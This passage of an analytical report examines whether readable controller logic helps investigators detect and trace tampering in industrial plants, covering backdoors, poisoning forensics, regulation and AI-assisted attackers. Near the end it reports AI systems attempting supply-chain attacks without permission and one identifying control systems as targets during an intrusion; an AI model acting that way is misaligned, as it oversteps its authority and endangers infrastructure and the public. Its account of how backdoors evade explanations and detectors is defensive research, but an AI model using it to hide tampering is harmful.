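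When a neural controller keeps learning, its weights change and nobody can give a reason for each change. Suppose the tank's network learns a little every night and the last trusted copy is 30 days old. All 81 weights have drifted since then, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an intruder has also shifted nine of them by 0.08. If investigators list every weight that has moved by more than 0.08, they can expect to list about 12. The intruder will not have touched about eight of those, and the list will miss about half of the nine that the intruder changed.

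Nightly copies would make the comparison much easier. If each night's drift is independent of the last, its standard deviation is about 0.009, so a sudden shift of 0.08 would stand out because it is almost nine times as large. A year of nightly copies of this network would take up about 120 kB. The copies would help less if the intruder had tampered with the training data, because ordinary training would then make the harmful changes, perhaps in steps no larger than usual.

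If engineers retrain the network from scratch, comparing weights is close to useless, because two equally good networks can have entirely different weights. Their behaviour can differ too. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used reinforcement learning to plant a behaviour in a small language model, in three training runs that differed only in their random numbers. On a set of test prompts, the finished models showed the behaviour 100%, 40% and 70% of the time. An investigator who retrains a controller to see whether a backdoor reappears should therefore do it several times.

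### Explaining what the change does

Readable logic is most clearly useful after an incident. It helped the FBI and its partners work out which safety instructions the added logic had overridden. When investigators have only a compiled program, software can give them some help. *Bridging the PLC Binary Analysis Gap* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts which compiler produced a PLC program and what the program is for. Investigators can then check whether a file does roughly what its owner believes, though the prediction is much less specific than a readable rung.

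Investigators can rerun a neural controller on the inputs recorded at the moment of the harmful command, changing one input at a time to see when the command returns to normal. If the harmful command disappears only when they change the set point, the set point is probably part of the trigger. For a controller with 480 inputs, changing each one once takes 480 runs. Defenders who inspect a network before an incident have to search for the trigger without a recorded harmful command to start from. But the experiment explains only the harm that has already happened, while an engineer who reads an added rung can also see what it would do in other conditions.

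Investigators can do this only if they have the weights or can at least run the controller. Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide investigations by access. An investigator with white-box access has the weights, the training data and the software that produced them. One with grey-box access has the logs and settings of an installed system, but not the weights or training data. One with black-box access can only observe inputs and outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider grey-box access the most common, since most organisations buy AI models from a supplier. A utility with grey-box access would depend on the supplier to compare weights or examine training data, even though the tampering might have happened at the supplier.

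### Finding how it got in

PLCs keep few records that could identify an intruder. Awad and colleagues cite research that found limited logging on industrial systems, and they point out that older devices may lack the memory for long-term logs. According to *A Forensic Logging System for Siemens Programmable Logic Controllers*, existing tools record a program's variables to help engineers diagnose faults, but these records are inadequate for a forensic investigation.

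Rais and colleagues examined a PLC whose vendor says the device keeps no logs, apart from a dump of data after a serious fault. They nevertheless found the names of the last computer and user to connect to it through the vendor's software, along with a trace of every program transferred to it and every switch between its operating modes. A trace of a transfer that the plant's engineers had no record of would be a strong sign of tampering.

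The transfer and mode traces are undated and go back only to the last restart. A restart is one of the first things an engineer might try on a misbehaving PLC, and in the NIST exercise the team reset theirs before reinstalling the program. On this PLC model, a reset would have erased the traces. One memory counter shows roughly how long the PLC has been running, so investigators could at least detect an unreported restart.

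Evidence stored outside the PLC is more durable. The FBI and its partners recommend checking the logs of every connected device, including workstations, operator displays and modems. If the plant was recording its network traffic, investigators may be able to recover the program that the intruder sent. Rais and colleagues cite researchers who did this with the decompiler in the vendor's software, and note that a program is much easier to find in a recorded transfer than in a copy of the PLC's memory. Awad and colleagues describe a proposed device that sits between the network and the PLC and logs connection requests and traffic. Its log would survive a restart of the PLC, but somebody has to install the device before the attack.

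The same records would help investigators if someone replaced a neural controller's weights after installation. If the running weights match the supplier's original file, any backdoor in them was there before delivery, and investigators have to look at how the supplier trained the network.

### Tracing a backdoor to its training data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a way to trace a network's wrong answer to the training examples that caused it. Investigators need the network, all of its training data and the exact input that produced the wrong answer. The software then works by elimination:

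1. It divides the training examples into two groups, according to how each example affects the weights.
2. It adjusts the network to remove one group's influence.
3. If the adjusted network is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the software clears that group.
4. It divides the remaining examples again, and stops when it can't clear any more.

The examples left at the end are the ones suspected of being poisoned. The test works because clean examples compete with the backdoor. In one experiment, a measure of how strongly the network resisted the wrong answer fell from 0.09 to 0.02 when the software removed a clean group, and rose to 6.91 when it removed a poisoned group.

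Shan and colleagues judge training examples in groups because a single poisoned example has little effect. A standard method that scores examples one by one reached less than 69% accuracy on a small image dataset and had not finished on a large one after 15 days of running on four graphics processors.

The paper's own method took between 2 and 209 minutes in nine experiments on image and malware classifiers. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. In one experiment, where 5,000 of 50,000 training images were poisoned, it found about 4,945 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones. It also correctly ruled out poisoning in every test where the wrong answer was an ordinary mistake or came from a manipulated input. A plant would need that ability, because a faulty sensor can cause the same harm as a backdoor.

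After finding the poisoned records, investigators still need a trustworthy history of where each record came from to identify who put them there. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might try to frame an innocent data provider, and they want a person to confirm the findings before anyone acts on them. Their method doesn't cover attackers who change the weights directly.

Later methods have done well in similar tests. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports almost perfect retrieval of the responsible images when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), a method for language models found the poisoned examples among 5,000 with nearly 100% precision, although several established methods did poorly on the same task.

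*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding the responsible party instead of individual records. In federated learning, many organisations train one network together without sharing their data. Suppose 100 water utilities train a dosing controller this way, and the controller gives a dangerously high dose on one input. For each utility, the method adds up how far its contributions pushed the network towards that dose. A utility with dirty water might score highly for innocent reasons, so the method calculates a second score on an unrelated input, where the innocent utility still pushes towards high doses but the attacker doesn't.

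In 15 tests on image and text classifiers, the method correctly identified at least 95% of the contributors as malicious or innocent. It relies on versions of the network and contributions saved during training, which took up about 15 GB in one test. The same records for the tank's 81 numbers would take up about 5 MB. Jia and colleagues also found that Shan and colleagues' method does worse when some kinds of training example are much more common than others. Plant records usually have this imbalance because they consist mostly of normal operation.

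All of these tests used networks that learned from a fixed set of examples. Many learned controllers instead use reinforcement learning, where the results look much less encouraging. Nautiyal tested several tracing methods on the language model with the planted behaviour, whose cause was known. The methods seemed to do more than four times better than chance, but ranking the training steps by how much each one changed the model, without any information about the behaviour, did about as well. The methods could identify the steps in which the model had learned something, but not the attempts that had taught it the behaviour. The results of more detailed tests varied from run to run.

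Retraining was slower but worked better. In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without the attempts that had taught it the behaviour, and the behaviour became 15 to 35 percentage points less common. Leaving out the same number of unrelated attempts had no effect. Retraining a large model this way takes a lot of compute, but a plant controller may be small enough to make it practical. If one training run takes an hour, investigators with 24 months of records could leave out one month at a time and finish in a day, or in three days if they repeat each run three times. They should then look more closely at any month whose removal weakens the backdoor.

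For a controller trained in a simulator, like the one for the laboratory tanks, there may be no plant records to search. Investigators would have to check the simulator and the scoring rule, which are ordinary software they can read and compare with stored copies.

Ladder logic written by an AI assistant can also contain a harmful rung that the assistant learned from a poisoned file. Reading the program would show an investigator what the rung does, but not where the assistant learned it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) studies how to trace malicious suggestions from AI coding tools back to the files the tools learned from.

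### Restoring a clean version

Engineers can reinstall either kind of controller from a stored copy, but they can read the copy first only if it is a ladder program. They should save the PLC's memory before reinstalling, to preserve the evidence.

If there is no clean copy of a neural controller, engineers can retrain it, which avoids the repair problem that Reese and colleagues consider unsolved. The result depends on how much of the poisoned data they can remove first. Jia and colleagues tried this on an image classifier after their method had missed a tenth of the malicious contributors. Retraining without the contributors it had found cut the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%, and normal accuracy rose slightly, from 81.9% to 82.8%. For a chemical doser, 5.6% could still be far too high. Engineers would also have to test the new network from scratch, because they can't read it as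 they could a rewritten program.

### The six stages compared

The table shows the basis for each entry. All the real cases involve rule-based controllers. The experiments on neural networks used classifiers, language models, games and simulated robots. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate their guide to AI investigations with an invented incident at a financial firm.

| Stage | Rule-based controller | Basis | Neural controller | Basis |
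|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Physical effects, lost connections or a message; occasionally odd logic | Real cases | The same outward signs; a replay may show when commands became abnormal | Reasoning |
| Confirming a change | Compare with a known-good copy | Real cases | Compare the weights with a known-good copy | Reasoning |
| Confirming without a clean copy | Read the logic, or check it against a written requirement | Experiments | Run a backdoor detector, which usually gives only a probability | Experiments |
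| Locating it | Find the changed rung or module | Real cases | List the changed weights; routine retraining blurs the list | Reasoning |
| Explaining it | Read what the logic does | Real cases | Vary the recorded inputs | Reasoning |
| | | | Search for the trigger | Experiments |
| Finding how it got in | Check network and workstation records | Real cases | Check the same records if someone replaced the weights | Reasoning |
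| | Recover traces from PLC memory | Experiments | Trace the backdoor to poisoned data; unreliable so far for reinforcement learning | Experiments |
| Restoring a clean version | Reinstall a stored copy after reading it | Reasoning | Reinstall a stored copy | Reasoning |
| | | | Retrain without the poisoned data | Experiments |

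## What current rules require, and what a legibility mandate would cost

Investigators can read a controller's logic after an incident only if the plant was running readable logic beforehand. Neither the EU AI Act, nor the main international standard for safety systems, nor the security rules for the North American grid require readable logic, though the AI Act and the grid rules do call for measures to find tampering.

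### What government agencies advise

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) contains guidance from nine agencies in seven countries on learned systems in industrial plants. The agencies state that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary".

The agencies recommend that plants explore interpretable models "where possible", or tools that make an AI's decisions easier to understand. They call it an open question whether such tools would be good enough for industrial plants. They want explainability because without it errors are hard to diagnose, audits are harder and recovery takes longer. They list the manipulation of AI models and data as a separate risk, and recommend secure development, careful integration and testing to address it. So they do not present explainability as a defence against tampering, although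 easier diagnosis would help someone investigating it.

Their advice on logging is more directly useful to investigators. A plant should record the AI's inputs and outputs, and its logs should support forensic analysis. The logs should also identify the AI separately from people and other machines, so that investigators can tell its commands from an operator's. With these records, investigators could replay an incident on a stored copy of the controller, even if no one can read the controller itself.

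CISA and its partners would also limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. An operator can't approve a new pump speed every second, so the practical approach for a fast loop is to set thresholds at which an operator has to step in. The agencies also want plants to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI performs badly. This is easy on the example tank, where PID works well. At the Yokkaichi distillation column, operators would have to adjust the valves by hand again, and the agencies warn that staff who rely on AI can lose their manual skills.

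Their firmest statement is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. This wouldn't apply to a small neural network that sets a pump speed.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For AI in products that already fall under certain EU product-safety laws, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Machinery will follow its own sector rules, which should include matching AI requirements by that date.

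Three articles of the EU AI Act matter most for tampering. *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. A controller can meet this requirement very easily. The output of the tank's network might be "run the pump at 50%", which any operator can interpret without knowing why the network produced that number. Suppliers must provide information that helps explain the output only "where applicable". *Recital 72*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that these duties are meant to address the opacity of some AI systems and help the organisations that use them meet their own obligations. It does not mention tampering.

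*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, which should be useful after an incident. But the article's detailed list of what to record covers only certain biometric systems. A water utility's controller could log every alarm and restart but not the sensor readings needed for a replay.

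*Article 15* of the EU AI Act explicitly requires suppliers to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent and detect attacks that tamper with training data or pre-trained components. A supplier could try to meet this duty with data checks, hashes or a backdoor detector, without making the network readable. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15. A product that meets the cybersecurity requirements of a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, also counts as meeting those of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

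All of this depends on whether a controller is a "safety component". Under the 2026 amendment, a system meant solely to optimise performance has no safety function. But the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that a component also qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger people or property. A network that adjusts chemical doses to save money at a waterworks might qualify, because a wrong dose could make people ill.

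In the European Commission's draft examples, an AI pressure sensor in a drinking water network counts as a safety component, but a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines does not, partly because the existing safety systems work independently of it. A supplier of a learned dosing controller could make the same argument, although its product gives commands and the pipeline tool only makes predictions. If regulators accepted the argument, installing a separate safety system could exempt the controller from the duties on logging and poisoned data.

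AI used solely for cybersecurity also falls outside the critical infrastructure category, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft guidelines by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald. That would probably exclude a neural monitor used only to detect attacks, even though Walita and colleagues showed that such monitors can carry backdoors.

Older designs are exempt too. A supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Since plants often keep controllers for decades, some networks designed before December 2027 could still be running in the 2040s without ever meeting these requirements. It is unclear whether retraining such a network would count as a design change.

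The Act may still encourage legible controllers indirectly. It defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and a handwritten ladder program probably falls outside that definition. A supplier could therefore avoid the paperwork by choosing ladder logic.

### Safety standards and grid rules

Engineers who build safety systems mostly work to IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or to industry standards derived from it. The current edition, from 2010, comes closest to discouraging opaque logic where it recommends against using AI to correct faults for all but the least demanding safety functions. The committee vote on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to a catalogue entry from IEC (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

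The new edition will address AI more directly. Its drafts sort AI into three classes, from software that engineers can assess with existing safety methods (class I) to software for which no adequate methods exist (class III). A draft from BSI, the UK standards body, allows class II only if engineers also follow a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, parts of which are still in development. An earlier report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes risks and methods but sets no requirements.

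IEC 61508 mainly covers faults and honest mistakes, and tampering is largely outside its scope. Engineers have to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but IEC refers them to a separate series on industrial security, IEC 62443, for guidance on defences. A readable safety program should help engineers find faults and mistakes, but anyone who cites IEC 61508 to justify a legibility mandate for security is relying on an argument about safety.

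A rule for the electricity grid is much closer to the security aim. NERC, which sets binding reliability standards in North America, requires operators of the highest-impact control systems to check for changes to their recorded configuration at least once every 35 days. The standard, CIP-010, covers firmware and installed software, and operators must investigate any unauthorised change they find. They can detect changes by comparing files or version records, so the rule would work equally well for ladder logic and weights. An intruder's change could still run for up to five weeks before operators had to check for it.

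### Three possible mandates

Regulators who wanted to go further could write at least three different rules, and supporters of "legible" or "explainable" control do not always say which one they mean.

| Rule | On the tank | What investigators can read | What reading can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible controller | A rung or PID formula runs the pump | The logic that gave the commands, if it matches the running code | False readings and changed settings |
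| Readable explanation | The network runs the pump, and a small decision tree describes it | A description of how the network usually behaves | A backdoor that the description leaves out |
| Legible safety system | The network runs the pump, and a separate rung stops it at 90 gallons | The limits on the network | Harm within the limits |

Requiring a legible safety system is the cheapest of the three, because the plant keeps its learned controller. The ENEOS plant already has rule-based limits and separate safety systems. The new ISO/IEC specification also covers this arrangement, in which non-AI safety functions protect a system that uses AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

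This design also uses readable logic where it is easiest to check. The limits for one tank may fit on a single rung, which an engineer can check in full or a computer can verify. The plant can log each time the rung overrides the network. If overrides normally happen once a year and then happen three times in a week, engineers have a good reason to examine the network.

The limits don't prevent harm that stays within them. Suppose a dosing controller may add between 1 and 4 milligrams of a chemical per litre, and the water currently needs 3. A backdoored network could hold the dose at 1 for a week without crossing a limit. Intruders can also attack the limits. In the case from the FBI advisory, they added logic that overrode the safe limits in a readable program, and Triton altered the firmware underneath a readable program. The safety system would need the checks on running code described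 earlier, such as attestation, as much as any other controller does.

### Why a readable approximation can miss a backdoor

Suppliers would like a rule that required only an explanation, since they could keep the neural network and attach a readable model of it. The usual way to make such a model is to run the network on many inputs, record its outputs, and train a small decision tree to reproduce them.

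Suppose the network has a backdoor that affects one input in a million. If the supplier records 100,000 answers, there is a 90% chance that none of them involves the backdoor:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.90

The tree would then contain no trace of it. Recording 10 million answers would capture about ten harmful ones, but a tree small enough to read has no room for a separate leaf for those ten. It would group them with thousands of normal ones and give the normal answer.

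An accuracy test would not help detect the backdoor. If a regulator required the tree to match the network on 99% of inputs, the tree could still be wrong on 10,000 times as many inputs as the backdoor affects. An engineer who read the tree would correctly learn that the network pumps harder when the water is low, but not that it sometimes does something else.

This blind spot can help investigators after an incident. If the backdoor was there from the start, replaying the incident on a stored copy of the weights produces the same harmful command, so nothing looks wrong. The tree produces the normal command instead, and the mismatch can show when the network departed from its usual behaviour, although it could also be an ordinary error in the tree. Someone other than the supplier should build the tree, because a supplier who planted a backdoor could also build a tree that made the backdoor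 look normal.

Running the same comparison live, as an alarm, would be harder. At one decision a second, a tree that matched the network 99% of the time would disagree with it about 860 times a day. Engineers could ignore small differences in pump speed, but then they might miss a backdoor that did its damage slowly.

The plant could also replace the network with the tree. This would remove any backdoor the tree had not copied, and the new controller would be legible if the tree was small enough. Whether the replacement is worthwhile depends on how well the tree controls the process.

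### What legibility costs in performance

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an influential method for replacing networks with trees. VIPER first runs a tree in the simulated system and records the situations it reaches. It then computes what the network would have done in each situation and trains a better tree on those answers, giving extra weight to situations where a wrong choice does more harm. The trees performed as well as the networks on a version of the video game Pong and on balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers also proved properties of the trees, including that one never loses a toy version of Pong.

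Buildings are closer to industrial control. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024), An, Ding and Du built decision trees to control heating and cooling in simulated buildings. The trees used less energy than the learned method they were meant to replace and kept occupants more comfortable. Legibility did not reduce performance in those buildings or in the simulated shop robot, where Younesi and colleagues' formula did slightly better than their network.

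A tree is not always the most readable choice, however. Consider the tank's PID formula without its derivative term:

pump speed = 4 × e + 0.1 × S

If the shortfall e ranges from 0 to 15 gallons and the error sum S from 0 to 400, the speed ranges from 0 to 100%. A standard decision tree gives one fixed speed per leaf. For the tree to stay within 2 percentage points of the formula, the formula's speeds within each leaf can't differ by more than 4 points. The largest such leaf covers half a gallon of e and 20 units of S, so the tree needs at least 30 × 20 = 600 leaves to replace a formula that has two gains. A mandate that accepted only rules and trees would make this controller much harder to read.

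The short formulas that Cyranka and colleagues derived from neural controllers got stuck in bad behaviour more often than the original networks did. Much smaller networks trained from the same originals had less of this problem than the formulas.

Cyranka and colleagues also warn that an adversary who knew about these weak spots could push the system into one. The attack wouldn't change the controller, so defenders would have no altered logic to find. A plant that replaced its network with a formula derived from it, to make tampering easier to detect, could become more exposed to this kind of attack.

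The studies used a game, simple mechanical systems, a simulated robot and simulated buildings, so they are only weak evidence about what a legibility mandate would cost at a refinery or a waterworks.

### The case for legible models and the case for learned ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known argument for legible models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the original model on every input, it would be the original model and could replace the opaque version. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. She also disputes the assumption that opaque models are more accurate, at least for data whose columns have a clear meaning. She argues that many different models often fit such data about equally well. If so, at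 least one of them may well be readable.

Rudin was writing mainly about decisions such as bail and medical treatment, not about tampering. The argument about explanations applies very well to tampering, since a backdoor makes the explanation wrong on inputs the attacker has chosen. The argument about accuracy applies less reliably. Plant data does consist of variables with clear meanings, such as level, flow and pressure, but a controller's commands change its later inputs, so two controllers that agree closely on recorded data can behave very differently once they run the plant.

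The case for keeping learned controllers is that readable ones handle some processes badly. At Yokkaichi, the alternative was a person making about 96 adjustments a day. A strict mandate would bring back manual control unless engineers found a formula that worked, and the plant would lose whatever steam savings the learned controller actually provides. Manual control is also not obviously safer. Plants running other processes could lose much less under a mandate. The network for the simulated chemical reactor imitated a conventional controller that needed more computation, so a plant might be able to run the original on a faster computer. However, an engineer could not easily check that controller's commands by hand either.

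Rudin suggests a rule against using opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well, which would avoid the worst of these drawbacks. Under such a rule, the two laboratory tanks would have to use PID, while the Yokkaichi column could probably keep its learned controller. The comparison would have to include rare and extreme conditions, because the formulas Cyranka and colleagues derived would have passed a test of average performance. Somebody independent would also have to tune the readable controller, since a supplier selling a neural controller has little reason to find the best PID gains.

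## Whether legibility still protects against a more capable adversary

A plant that chooses PID over a neural network this year may still be running that PID loop in the 2040s. Premise 5 is that legible controllers will still make tampering easier to find then. Whether this is true depends on how attackers improve. They could become more skilled, work faster and on more targets at once, gain deeper access to suppliers, or learn more about the process they attack.

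An attacker's skill mainly threatens premise 3, because a more skilled attacker can make harmful logic look ordinary. An attacker's speed threatens premise 2, because someone has to find time to read the programs. Knowledge of the process weakens premises 1 and 3. Access to suppliers can weaken premise 2, but it sometimes makes legibility more valuable.

### AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

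On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other agencies warned that intruders were using AI to write attack scripts for Siemens PLCs and disguising the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools (NSA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, AA26-231A). The intruders looked for poorly protected PLCs in the US, then read and wrote data in them. The agencies think the intruders were testing their tools and preparing to cause disruption later. The most targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals and manufacturing.

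The agencies call this an active threat, but they report no disruption, damage or altered control program, and they name no group. The intruders wrote to data blocks, where a Siemens PLC can store values such as set points. An engineer who read only the ladder logic would not see a change there, so this activity fits premise 1 poorly.

Most of the advice on detection is about unusual activity, such as changes outside maintenance hours or without a matching work order. Defenders could use these signs equally well with a neural controller. Only the advice to check for changes in ladder logic depends on readable programs.

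According to NSA and its partners, AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working attack tools. Cary and Cebul (2020) instead forecast in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* that machine learning would help advanced attackers fail less often but would do little for less sophisticated ones. They were considering models that simulate a plant rather than systems that write code on request, which probably explains most of the difference.

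If AI mainly brings in beginners, much of the extra tampering may be crude enough for operators to notice without reading a program. Premise 3 is weaker if AI also helps attackers write harmful logic that an engineer would approve. The earlier study of compromised coding assistants indirectly suggests that it could.

### Tests on simulated industrial networks

In 2026 several organisations tested how far AI systems could get in attacks on industrial networks. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, runs its tests on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder range, Zero Energy.

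*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen ran tests in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos tested ten models by giving them information about possible targets and asking them to plan attacks.

| Date in 2026 | Test | Outcome |
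|---|---|---|
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview did not complete it |
| May | Cooling Tower | A newer version of the same model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| October | Booz Allen laboratory | AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment |
| October | Frenos planning test | Three of ten models succeeded in about 90% of attempts |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run |

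AISI notes that in April the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so its failure was not clear evidence that it is weak at attacking industrial systems. The May result also has limits. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that its ranges at that time were small networks without active defences, and that the model started with access to them.

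Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the public versions might have refused. The result is good evidence that AI can get through a defended network, but weaker evidence about what it could do to a control program once inside.

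In the Booz Allen test, AI models went from a compromised device at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. In the Frenos test, three models that the company considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32% of attempts, and the best American model with freely downloadable weights succeeded in 5%. Frenos did not name the models, and it tested attack plans rather than finished attacks. Both companies sell security services, which is a reason to want independent replication.

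These tests measured whether AI systems could plan an attack, reach equipment or move it, not whether an engineer could have found the tampering afterwards, so they are only indirect evidence about premise 5.

However, in February 2026, AISI estimated that leading models could reliably complete cyber tasks of a length that had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The next two models AISI reported on were well above this trend.

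Attackers may soon be able to download models that match today's leading closed ones on cyber tasks and run them without a supplier's restrictions. In July, AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on these tasks. If that gap also applies to Cooling Tower, a downloadable model could match the May result by the end of 2026.

### When there are too many programs to read

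Suppose intruders reach 200 PLCs in one night and might have changed any of their programs. An engineer who needs three hours to read each program in full would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, to check them all. A faster attacker makes this problem worse even if its code is no harder to understand.

Defenders can save most of that time by comparing files first. If the plant has a known-good copy of each PLC's program, software can find the altered programs and list the changed rungs. At ten minutes per PLC, an engineer could judge those changes in about 33 hours. Legibility still helps here, but only because the plant has stored copies and can retrieve the running code.

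With neural controllers, software could identify the altered files just as quickly. The engineer could put the stored weights back on all 200 devices without understanding any of the changes. Legibility would therefore do little for a utility that mainly wanted to restore service after a large attack. It would help more if the utility also wanted to find out what the intruders were trying to do, or did not trust the stored copies.

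### Deeper access to suppliers

An attacker inside a supplier can tamper with a controller before the plant receives it, in which case the plant's first stored copy is already bad. NSA and its partners warn that system integrators, the contractors who build and maintain control systems, may have remote access to PLCs. Plant owners may not realise that this exposes their equipment.

AI systems have also attempted supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it relies on. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted these attacks without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October, AISI examined why another model, Mythos 5, had pursued one without permission during testing. These cases show that AI systems sometimes try such attacks without being asked, but not that anyone has used AI to break into a controller supplier.

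Legibility helps most against harmful logic that a supplier delivers, since a buyer can read the program without needing a clean copy. One supplier's program may also have many readers. Suppose 300 plants receive the same altered module and ten of them have an engineer read it. If each engineer has a 4 in 15 chance of spotting the problem, the rate in the small ladder logic contest, the chance that at least one does is

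1 − (11/15)^10 ≈ 0.95

That is probably too optimistic, because engineers with similar training tend to miss the same things. Even so, a warning from one careful plant could protect the other 299. If the supplier had shipped a neural controller with a backdoor, the ten engineers could have inspected the weights and learned nothing. They could have run detectors, but the same detector would give the same result at all ten plants.

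An attacker could instead tamper with the supplier's compiler or firmware. All 300 plants would then have a correct program to read but would be running a different one, as in Thompson's argument. Access to suppliers therefore strengthens the case for readable logic only when somebody can check that the logic matches the running code.

### Better knowledge of the process

An attacker seeking to cause specific physical damage needs to understand the plant as well as its computers. Cary and Cebul describe this as combining a hacker's skill with an industrial engineer's knowledge. In some past attacks, intruders spent up to seven months in a target before acting. Every plant has its own layout and equipment, so what they learned at one was of limited use at the next.

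This barrier seems to be getting lower. *2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* (Lee, 2026), a briefing from the security company Dragos, reports that attackers have been mapping control loops, working out which sensors, controllers and equipment belong together. Lee takes this as evidence that they understand operations at the process level. Dragos also saw attackers move from reconnaissance towards attempted disruption during 2025.

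AI can supply some of this knowledge. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests which indicated that Anthropic's model Claude could help hackers develop strategies against PLCs used by water utilities. Claw Times describes a Dragos report on an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. The intruders were using Claude, which identified the industrial control systems as a valuable target without being told to look for them. However, recognising that a control system is valuable takes far less knowledge than understanding how it works.

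An attacker who understands the process has less need to alter the controller's logic. In the NIST exercise, the intruder caused all the damage by choosing valid settings, so the controller would have contained nothing wrong, whether it was a readable program or a neural network. If more attacks work this way, premise 1 will be true less often, and better inspection of the logic will not make up for that.

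### Readable logic informs attackers too

For an intruder, a ladder program is one of the best descriptions of a process to steal. An intruder who reads the tank's rung can see that one sensor, at the 90-gallon mark, is all that stops the pump, which they couldn't learn by merely opening the file with the neural controller's 81 numbers. A legibility mandate might therefore help attackers plan as much as it helps defenders investigate.

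The 2026 campaign against US infrastructure provides evidence for this objection. The FBI and its partners found that intruders had copied project files off PLCs before modifying or deleting logic. The intruders used the manufacturers' own programming software, so they could view the programs much as a plant engineer would. The agencies don't say how much the intruders learned from the files, but at one victim the new logic overrode exactly the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. They probably could not have done that without reading the program.

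Keeping the logic secret would be a weak defence, though. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even after the enemy learns how it works. The principle applies fairly well to plants, because integrators, former employees and backup servers may hold copies of a program. Once a copy leaks, the plant can't redesign its process as easily as it can change a password.

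The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a cipher has a secret key that protects messages even after the design leaks, while a tank has only its access controls and float switch. Keeping the design secret may also delay attackers, which is useful when they have to spend months studying a plant.

But a neural controller is less opaque to attackers than it seems. Anyone who steals the weights can run them on different inputs, just as a defender can. Intruders can also learn about the process from operator displays and the plant's historian. Cary and Cebul recommend protecting the historian because attackers could train a model of the process on its contents. Investigators need those same records to replay an incident, so deleting them to keep them from attackers would mostly hurt the plant.

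Engineers also need the program for every fault, change and inspection, whereas an intruder has to steal it only once. Plants can restrict who reads it without making it unreadable. NSA and its partners recommend turning on Siemens' "know-how protection", which uses a password to stop others from opening parts of a program. They also recommend checking for differences between the stored and running ladder logic.

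The two recommendations are compatible if the plant has the password. If only the integrator has it, investigators may be unable to open the part of the program they most need to read. To solve this, a mandate could require that the plant, not just its supplier, be able to read the deployed logic.

### AI systems as reviewers

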